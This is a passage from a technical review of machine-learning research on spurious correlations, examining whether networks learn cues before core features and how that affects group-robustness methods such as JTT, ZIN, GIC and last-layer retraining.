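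The main experiment used 20 pairs of features in simple English sentences. The core feature was whether a sentence was grammatical, as in "no girl ever played" compared with "a girl ever played". The cues included sentence length, tense and whether the nouns were singular. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of conflicting examples at which the model classified test sentences almost perfectly. The easier the core feature was relative to the cue, the smaller this share, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

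The core feature was the easier one in roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs, depending on the model. In one task, the model had to judge whether a verb could go without its object, as in "I know what you recognized". This core feature was easier to detect than whether the nouns were singular, which took at least three times as many bits. It was harder to detect than the length of the sentence, which took about a fifth as many bits as the core feature, or fewer.

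When the core feature was clearly easier, the models used it even when the training data had no conflicting examples, so that the cue predicted every label. These feature pairs behave like Murali and colleagues' domino images with a hard cue on top. An error set would help little with them, since a model that has learned the grammar gets both aligned and conflicting sentences right. But the experiment measured how easy the features were before fine-tuning and whether the models used them afterward, so the order in which the models learned them during fine-tuning is an inference.

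Lovering and colleagues also say that they did not establish a causal link. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports a similar association in models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, which generalize better after fine-tuning when a linear classifier could already read the relevant knowledge from the pretrained model. It tests one kind of knowledge at a time, with no competing cue.

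#### The same test with reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on GPT-2 with a reward in place of labels. The model received the reward for writing positive text when the prompt contained the core feature and negative text when it did not. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the cue was the word "review" before the rating.

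With the easiest core features, the model earned a high reward on conflicting prompts without having seen any in training. Three harder features needed 1%, 5% and 50% conflicting prompts in training. Training never included prompts with the core feature but not the cue, and results on these were mixed. More conflicting examples taught the model not to rely on the cue, but often didn't teach it the core feature. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results cover only runs where training went reasonably well.

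### A strength score for each feature

In an informal set of experiments from 2026, researchers tested whether one number per feature could predict which of two features a classifier would use. They chose 37 features of text, including its language, whether it contains code, its tone and whether it makes a false claim. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on text in which two of these features always occurred together. For one pair, every training passage was either Spanish code or English prose. When they tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features point to different answers, it classified the passages by language.

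For features $A$ and $B$, the score $D_{AB}$ is the average log-odds that the classifier gives to $A$'s answer over $B$'s on the two kinds of test passage. Suppose that the classifier favours the language's answer by 8 on Spanish prose and by 2 on English code (invented figures). The average is 5, which corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1. The researchers then gave each feature a strength $s$, chosen so that

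$$D_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B$$

across 663 pairs. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two ratings predicting the result of a game.

To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the other pairs and predicted which feature would win. Their predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal representations. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first almost always beat the third.

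As with Lin and colleagues' coloured digits, one training set can serve two tasks. A set of Spanish code and English prose is cue-first for training a code detector and core-first for training a language detector, because language is the stronger feature. Any pair of features with a clear difference in strength can become a core-first task if the stronger one is the target, so how often such tasks arise depends on what people want to classify. Language and the replacement of letters with digits ranked among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy ranked among the weakest. JTT's assumption that the cue is learned first is therefore more plausible for a lie detector than for a language detector.

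The researchers also addressed the causal question by changing a feature's intensity instead of comparing features that already differed. When they made the losing feature more intense, for example by filling a passage with lies instead of including only one, fine-tuned models moved towards that feature by an average of 3.7 on the log-odds scale. This changed the winner in 58% of near ties but not in clear contests. Intensity is only one way to make a feature easier.

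When the two features were nearly tied, the model also gave the same answer to nearly every passage in about 40% of fine-tuning runs. Such a model's errors would nearly all belong to one class, whatever the cue, much like the early errors on CivilComments. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

The researchers also added conflicting examples, labelled according to the weaker feature. They found that the number of these examples mattered, not their share of the training set. Lovering and colleagues kept the size of each training set fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of number from the effect of share.

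These results warrant some caution because, although people designed the experiments, an automated research system ran most of them, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They rate the work as slightly less rigorous than a halfway report from a research training programme. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall account around an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the passages, which other language models wrote and checked.

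### The effect of the training objective

The strength of a feature depends on the training method as well as the text. Across the 37 features, the rank correlation between the strengths for fine-tuning and for probes was only 0.63. Fine-tuned models relied heavily on short planted phrases that barely changed the average representation of a passage, while probes mostly relied on whichever feature changed that average more.

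Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, found a related effect during training. They compared two objectives on MultiNLI and FEVER, the usual multi-class one, where a model chooses between three labels, and a binary one, where it decides whether a single label applies. They tracked the average probability each model gave to the correct answer.

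| Examples | Multi-class objective, compared with binary |
|---|---|
| Aligned | Confidence rises more slowly and ends lower |
| Conflicting | Confidence starts to rise earlier and rises further |

They conclude that the multi-class model learns the cue more slowly and the core feature faster, which is good for a final classifier but bad for an identification model. They suggest that competition between the classes causes this. In a multi-class model the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one label raises the others. The model may then confidently label a sentence pair with no negation and little word overlap "neutral" simply because the pair lacks the cues for the other two labels.

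The comparison is somewhat uneven because random guessing gives the correct answer a probability of one third with three labels and one half with two. This could explain part of the gap on aligned examples, but not the gap on conflicting ones, where the multi-class model did better. Jeon and colleagues report a difference in speed but do not show that changing the objective reverses the order.

Their remedy trains one binary classifier per label and gives less weight to the examples that these classifiers get right. It scored 72.6% on HANS, a test set where word overlap is misleading, compared with 62.4% for standard training and 71.2% for the best earlier method. It beat the best earlier method by about two points on a similar test for FEVER, and the gain on a paraphrase task was 0.7 points. The paraphrase task has only two labels, so the multi-class objective is already binary and the gain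 probably comes from something else, such as the extra weighting. The method lowered accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data from 84.5% to 82.7%.

Learning order therefore depends on the training objective as well as the data. But in the experiments on feature strength, when one feature was clearly stronger, models favored the same feature whether they were trained with ordinary fine-tuning or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The objective probably matters most when the two features are close in strength, as they may be on MultiNLI.

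#### Two features in preference data

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, separate the two features within DPO itself. In their simplified model, the margin by which a model prefers one response over another is

$$\beta\left(\tilde\theta_c^\top\Delta\phi_c+\tilde\theta_s^\top\Delta\phi_s\right),$$

where $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$ are the differences between the responses in core and spurious features, $\tilde\theta_c$ and $\tilde\theta_s$ are the weights that training has added to those features, and $\beta$ sets the scale. If length is the cue, the model can come to rely on it in two ways. People may choose the longer response more often, or longer responses may also tend to be more accurate, so that length takes some of the credit for accuracy.

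Moya and colleagues measure how much a real language model relies on the cue by using pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in the cue. Any preference between them must come from the cue. Training on these pairs as ties, with each response winning half the time, makes the model rely on the cue less.

Their theory also implies that collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove the reliance, because both causes are properties of the data distribution. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the number of conflicting examples matters, not their share, since a larger dataset would contain more of them. The difference may arise because the theory assumes fixed features, while fine-tuning can change a network's features.

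### Cues that nobody has listed

In all of these designs, a researcher first chooses two features. The designs can show which one a given model relies on more under a given training method, but not the learning order in a dataset whose cues are unknown, because there is nothing to score the core feature against. The scores also don't extend easily to many features at once. When the strength-score experiments trained on six correlated features instead of two, the probes and fine-tuned models agreed only partly.

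Real training data contain cues that few people would think to list. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, a family of language models fine-tuned on the same data. The models had learned to skip their usual introduction to code when the prompt contained the phrase "Write a Python function". They also used a particular format for mathematical solutions when the question came with a character's backstory. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed these patterns most consistently, but the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models had learned them too.

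Probing a trained model for candidate cues is not a reliable substitute, because a model may represent a feature without misusing it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) discusses an earlier finding that cues can be easier to extract from models trained on balanced data. It argues that this happens with cues, such as negation, that combine with other features to determine a sentence's meaning. A probe can therefore detect such a cue in a model that interprets the sentence correctly.

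Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, instead look at how fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which doesn't require a list of cues. They split the change into directions ordered by size and removed the smaller ones. On CivilComments, this shrank the accuracy gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The shortcut seems to depend on the smaller directions, which would fit an early model whose errors barely reflect the identity cue. However, Sun and Troitskii call their evidence preliminary, and the size of a weight change cannot be used to tell when in training it happened.

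## Checking a dataset, and methods that do not assume the cue comes first

Someone who wants to use JTT or LfF on their own data rarely knows how strong its features are, but can often name a cue they suspect. Three checks can then help show whether the network learns that cue first. The first two compare examples where the cue agrees with the label to examples where it conflicts, so they can't work if the cue agrees with the label on every training example.

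### Counting conflicting examples among the errors

The most direct check is to measure enrichment, which is how much more common conflicting examples are among the identification model's errors than in the whole training set. After the model is trained, someone labels the cue in a random sample of its errors and in a separate random sample of the training set. Sampling the errors separately requires less labelling, because a single random sample of the training set contains few errors. If the model gets 5% of the examples wrong, 2,000 labelled examples include only about 100 errors.

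Small samples make enrichment hard to read. Suppose that 5% of the training examples are conflicting and an annotator labels 200 errors. If enrichment is 1, the expected number of conflicting examples is 200 × 0.05 = 10, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200\times0.05\times0.95}\approx3.1.$$

Under a binomial distribution, the count falls between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time, so the measured enrichment can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6 by chance alone. Finding 14 conflicting examples would be no reason to think the network had learned the cue. The next table shows how often a sample of 200 errors would give a count above 16.

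| True enrichment | Expected conflicting examples | Chance of more than 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 15 | About 33% |
| 2 | 20 | About 80% |
| 3.3 | 33 | Over 99% |

With 1,000 labelled errors, the range expected from chance narrows to roughly 0.7 to 1.3. These figures treat the 5% as known. If it is also estimated from only 200 labelled examples, a true enrichment of 1 can easily be measured as anything from about 0.4 to 2.4. Labelling 2,000 examples for the second sample removes nearly all of this extra uncertainty.

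Rare classes can raise or lower enrichment regardless of what the network has learned, as they did on CelebA, so the comparison should be made within each class. This makes each sample smaller, and with 100 errors per class, chance alone could produce anywhere from 1 to 10 conflicting examples. Annotators should also note whether each recorded label is correct, since they are already looking at the example and wrong labels are the main danger in a core-first setting.

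An enrichment near 1 means the error set does not help find conflicting examples, but the cue may still do harm. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line down the middle of randomly chosen images from one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ranked the training images by the network's error after ten epochs. When the line was a strong signal, nearly all the marked images were in the easier half of the ranking. When it was only slightly stronger than the core feature, they were spread evenly through the ranking. Even so, adding the weaker line to test images from another class made the network assign 13.8% of them to the marked class, compared with 58.0% for the stronger line.

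### Comparing the two loss curves

The second check tracks the average loss on aligned and conflicting examples during training. It needs cue labels on enough examples of both kinds. At a correlation strength of 95%, finding 100 conflicting examples means labeling about 2,000 random ones. The check should measure both losses several times in the first epoch, since the informative period may be short.

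A gap between the curves is not enough to show that the cue came first. A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* suggests a better test for two-class tasks. When the cue grows faster than the core feature, the expected loss for a period early in training is below log 2 on aligned examples and above it on conflicting ones. Log 2, about 0.69, is the loss of a model that gives each answer a probability of one half.

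The growth rates for the solid colour and the faint tint show the difference. The table gives the losses at one early moment, when each example's margin equals 0.4 times its growth rate.

| Version | Loss on aligned images | Loss on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Solid colour (cue first) | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Faint tint (core first) | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Both versions have a gap, but the loss on conflicting images rises above 0.69 only with the solid colour. With the tint, both losses fall from the start.

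Classes of unequal size can create the same pattern, so this check needs a comparison within classes or a loss that weights classes equally. Wrong labels keep the average loss high in both groups, but the median loss is less sensitive to them. The theorem assumes random starting weights, so a pretrained network may not show the pattern clearly.

### Training on each feature alone

The third check compares how quickly a network learns each feature without the other. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* did a version of this check on Waterbirds by also giving the network the bird alone and the background alone while it trained on the full images. For landbirds on land, the network's outputs settled much sooner for the background than for the bird.

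That test trained one network on both features together. A cleaner version trains two networks from the same starting weights, one on each part of the image, and counts the updates each needs to reach a chosen accuracy. Both networks must be able to reach that accuracy. A background that agrees with the label 95% of the time can't predict it with 98% accuracy on new images, however easy it is to learn.

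Separating the core feature from the cue can be difficult. Waterbirds images are birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the two are already separate, but in ordinary photographs someone has to outline the object. Cutting out a bird can also leave a bird-shaped hole, and a network may still recognize the species from its outline. In a sentence pair, removing a negation word changes the correct label. An alternative is to keep the inputs whole, select a subset in which cue and label are unrelated, and train one network to predict the cue and another to predict the label.

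A large difference in learning speed is good evidence of which feature the network learns first, but a small one isn't, because this check doesn't account for competition between the features. In the combined data, a cue that the network has already learned slows its learning of the core feature.

### A few hard examples can teach the cue

The checks treat the order in which features are learned as a property of the whole dataset. Mulchandani and Kim found that it also matters which examples contain the cue. They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and used its early errors to rank the images of one class by difficulty. They then drew their cue, a line, on 100 images, 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network.

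When the 100 marked images were the hardest in their class, the new network assigned almost every test image from another class to the marked class if the image had the line. When they were the easiest, the network made almost no such mistakes, even with a wider line. Reliance on the line grew faster and faster as the marked images became harder.

They repeated the test on MultiNLI after removing every pair with a negation word. They added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradiction pairs, and then to entailment and neutral test pairs.

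| Training pairs with "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that examples with easy core features don't contribute to spurious correlations. The results on photographs support this, but on MultiNLI even the easiest sentence pairs caused a 12-point drop.

According to the theory, this is probably because an example has little loss left once the core feature gives the right answer with high confidence, so training on it barely increases the network's reliance on the cue. Hard examples keep a high loss, which the cue can still help reduce. With the easiest images, the network relied on the line in the first few epochs but had stopped by the end of training, so a network can learn a cue early and still ignore it later.

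Mulchandani and Kim also trained a gender classifier on CelebA photographs in which some men and no women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the photographs of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of those photographs, starting with the easiest, didn't help.

### Discarding or upweighting hard examples

JTT gives hard examples extra weight, while this result suggests discarding some of them. Either can be right, depending on what makes the examples hard. If the network learned the cue first, most hard examples conflict with the cue, and discarding them strengthens the correlation between cue and label. If the difficulty comes from the core feature, most hard examples are aligned with the cue, and the network learns the cue from them.

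In the earlier example of 1,000 digits, where the identification model gets 10% of each group wrong, JTT gives the 95 aligned errors a total weight of 1,900 and the 5 conflicting errors a total weight of 100. Most of the extra weight therefore goes to images with difficult shapes and a helpful colour. Mulchandani and Kim's evidence suggests that these images are the most likely to make the second network rely on colour, although their experiments did not test this on JTT.

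*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* shows how much the answer varies. The paper kept only 10% of each training set, chosen with the same difficulty score Mulchandani and Kim used, and then trained in the standard way with balanced classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Easiest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.1% | 39.9% | 62.2% |
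| Colored MNIST | 52.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| MetaShift | 35.2% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| UrbanCars-B (photographs of cars) | 28.5% | 35.6% | 51.1% |

Training on the hardest examples worked far better than training on a random sample for the first two datasets, where networks learn the cue first, and far worse for the other two. The paper argues that scores of this kind mainly follow the cue, but the last two rows suggest that on some datasets they also measure something else. These results don't prove that the network learned the core feature first. The hard examples may have done worse because the training set lacked ordinary ones, and the MetaShift result varied by about 20 points between runs.

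The score comes from *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), which notes that examples with high scores are often noisy or difficult. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that existing methods for pruning training data can produce highly biased classifiers.

Mulchandani and Kim remove the hardest examples of each class when the cue barely affects difficulty, which requires no group labels. When the cue is strong, they remove only the hardest examples that contain it, which does require group labels. This second method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 86.7% and 72.6% for JTT. Users therefore need to know which case applies to their dataset before pruning it.

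Neither remedy has been tested in a setting where the core feature is clearly learned first. Mulchandani and Kim describe the cue in their harder-to-detect settings as slightly stronger than the core feature. They count how many examples contain the cue as part of its strength, so a "weaker" cue may just be rarer.

Pruning also has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) took networks that had already learned a rare cue and trained them for another 70 epochs without the examples that contained it. The networks relied on the cue about as much as before.

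### XRM and mistakes on unseen examples

XRM uses each of its two networks to classify the examples that the other trained on, so even fully trained networks make useful mistakes. The method still depends on learning order, because the mistakes reflect the feature the networks learned.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 coloured digits, with a correlation strength of 95% and 10% of the labels flipped. If both of XRM's networks learn shape, their mistakes are the 1,000 mislabelled images. If XRM then puts these images in separate groups and runs group DRO with the recorded labels, a shape classifier gets every image in those groups wrong. A colour classifier is right about 95% of the time in every group, so group DRO favours colour, the spurious cue.

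XRM's label replacement makes this worse, which is consistent with its poor results when Pezeshki and colleagues tested it with colour as the core feature. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) clusters a network's internal representations, which has the same weakness if the clusters follow the core feature.

### ZIN and the use of time or place

Other methods avoid the assumption by using information from outside the inputs and labels. After showing that the training data alone can't identify the core feature, Lin and colleagues proposed ZIN, which uses an extra variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. ZIN trains three parts together:

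- a feature extractor $\Phi$ with a shared classifier $\omega$
- a function $\rho$ that uses only $Z$ to assign each example to one of $K$ environments
- a separate classifier $\omega_k$ for each environment.

If $R$ is the average loss over all examples and $R_k$ is the part that comes from environment $k$, the objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\;R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

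The bracket measures how much a classifier made for one environment improves on the shared one. If $\Phi$ extracts a feature that relates to the label in the same way everywhere, a separate classifier does no better than the shared one and the penalty is zero. $\rho$ is chosen to split the times or places so that the penalty is as large as possible.

ZIN finds the core features $X_v$ under two conditions that use $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains when $X$ is known.

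1. For every split, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$. Knowing the environment must add nothing about the label once the core features are known.
2. For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some split satisfies $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for a fixed $C>0$. Every cue must change its relation to the label across some times or places.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, and that ZIN can fail if either one doesn't hold. The proofs rely on further assumptions, such as every feature adding information about the label, and they don't cover general neural feature extractors.

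Neither condition involves how easy each feature is to learn. Suppose the two environments in MCOLOR are two years, and $Z$ is the year. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both years, so it incurs no penalty. Shape agrees 80% of the time in one year and 70% in the other. Once the shape is known, knowing the year reduces the remaining uncertainty about the label from 0.811 to 0.802 bits, which satisfies the second condition.

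Adding shape to colour lowers the ordinary loss by 0.098 bits and raises the penalty by 0.0056, so ZIN would use colour alone only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above about 17. This calculation assumes unlimited data and perfectly fitted classifiers.

#### Results and the choice of variable

Lin and colleagues didn't run ZIN on MCOLOR. Their closest test used artificial data with one core number and one cue number. In the version where the core number was clearly more predictive and EIIL failed, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 85.4%, 28 points above standard training. In all six versions, ZIN came within 0.7 points of IRM trained with the true environments. ZIN therefore works when the core feature is more predictive, but nobody seems to have tested it with a core feature that is easier to learn.

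The choice of $Z$ matters a great deal. In a related experiment, the strength of the cue varied from north to south but not from east to west. Worst-case accuracy was 77.2% when $Z$ was the north–south coordinate, 16.8% when it was the east–west coordinate, and 58.9% when it was the inputs and labels.

Results on real data were also mixed. In one CelebA task, the label was whether a person was smiling and the cue was gender. ZIN used labels for other attributes, such as age and glasses, as $Z$. With one attribute, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as standard training, but with seven it was 67.3%. In a task on land cover from satellite data, location worked better as $Z$ than climate (66.1% against 62.5%). Lin and colleagues attribute this to climate carrying information about the land cover itself, which violates the first condition.

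The first condition can fail in other ordinary cases. If doctors send patients to a specialist hospital *because* of their diagnosis, the hospital reveals information about the label. If annotators become more careful over the years, even a core feature will agree with the recorded label more often in later data, and ZIN will penalize it.

### GIC and a second dataset

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a second dataset in which the groups have different shares. Their method (GIC) trains a classifier to guess the cue, and then combines the guess $\hat y_s$ with the label $y$ to form groups. It minimizes

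$$H(y^{\text{tr}},\hat y_s^{\text{tr}})-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y^{\text{tr}}\mid\hat y_s^{\text{tr}})\,\|\,P(y^{\text{c}}\mid\hat y_s^{\text{c}})\big),$$

where "tr" marks the training data and "c" the comparison data. The first term is small when the guess predicts the label well. The second, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, rewards a guess whose relation to the label changes from one dataset to the other. If the comparison data have no labels, GIC uses the examples' internal representations in their place.

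Han and Zou used validation data for the comparison. With groups from GIC and a second stage that blends examples of the same class from different groups, worst-group accuracy was 86.3% on Waterbirds, 89.4% on CelebA and 72.5% on CivilComments, compared with 83.8%, 81.5% and 69.3% for JTT. Part of the gain comes from the blending. With group DRO as the second stage, GIC's groups gave 80.2% on Waterbirds and 82.1% on CelebA, compared with 77.2% and 81.7% for EIIL's groups. Han and Zou also used group labels on the validation set to decide when to stop training.

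GIC has not been tested on a dataset where the core feature is clearly easier to learn, though the learning order on CelebA is unclear. In principle it can handle such a dataset, but only if $\gamma$ is large enough. Suppose colour is the core feature and agrees with the label 85% of the time in both the training and comparison data, while shape agrees 80% of the time in training and 70% in the comparison data. If GIC had to choose between a guess based only on colour and one based only on shape, it would correctly pick shape as the cue only for $\gamma$ above about 3. Below that, it would pick colour because colour predicts the label better.

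The source of the comparison data matters even more. If each group makes up the same share of both datasets, the second term doesn't help and GIC amounts to ordinary error-based inference. When no second dataset exists, Han and Zou suggest making one by sampling the errors and non-errors of a standard network at different rates. This again assumes that the network learns the cue first. If it has instead learned shape, the core feature, then oversampling its errors adds mislabelled images to the comparison data. Shape would then agree with the label less often there, and GIC would mistake it for the cue.

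### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, often called deep feature reweighting (DFR), refits only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The cue doesn't predict the label in this set, so the new layer has to use other features. DFR doesn't guess groups, and it can work whichever feature the network learned first, as long as the network has learned the core feature well enough.

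In Han and Zou's comparison, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 70.1% on CivilComments. Its gain over standard training can be much smaller on other datasets. On MetaShift, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports 75.2% for DFR and 73.2% for standard training with balanced classes. None of these datasets is a clear test of the case where the core feature is learned before the cue. The closest test is Qiu and colleagues' retraining on Hard Staircase and Hard Domino, which worked much better than group inference.

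Building the balanced set requires many labels when conflicting examples are rare. In a balanced two-class task with a correlation strength of 95%, each conflicting group makes up 2.5% of the data, so finding 50 examples of each takes about 2,000 labels. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs, so it can also overfit a set this small.

With DFR, the user decides which feature is spurious by choosing what to balance. On MCOLOR, balancing the set by shape makes shape useless for predicting the label, so the new layer will rely on colour, as it should. Balancing by colour would make the layer rely on shape instead, and a validation set balanced in the same way wouldn't reveal the mistake.
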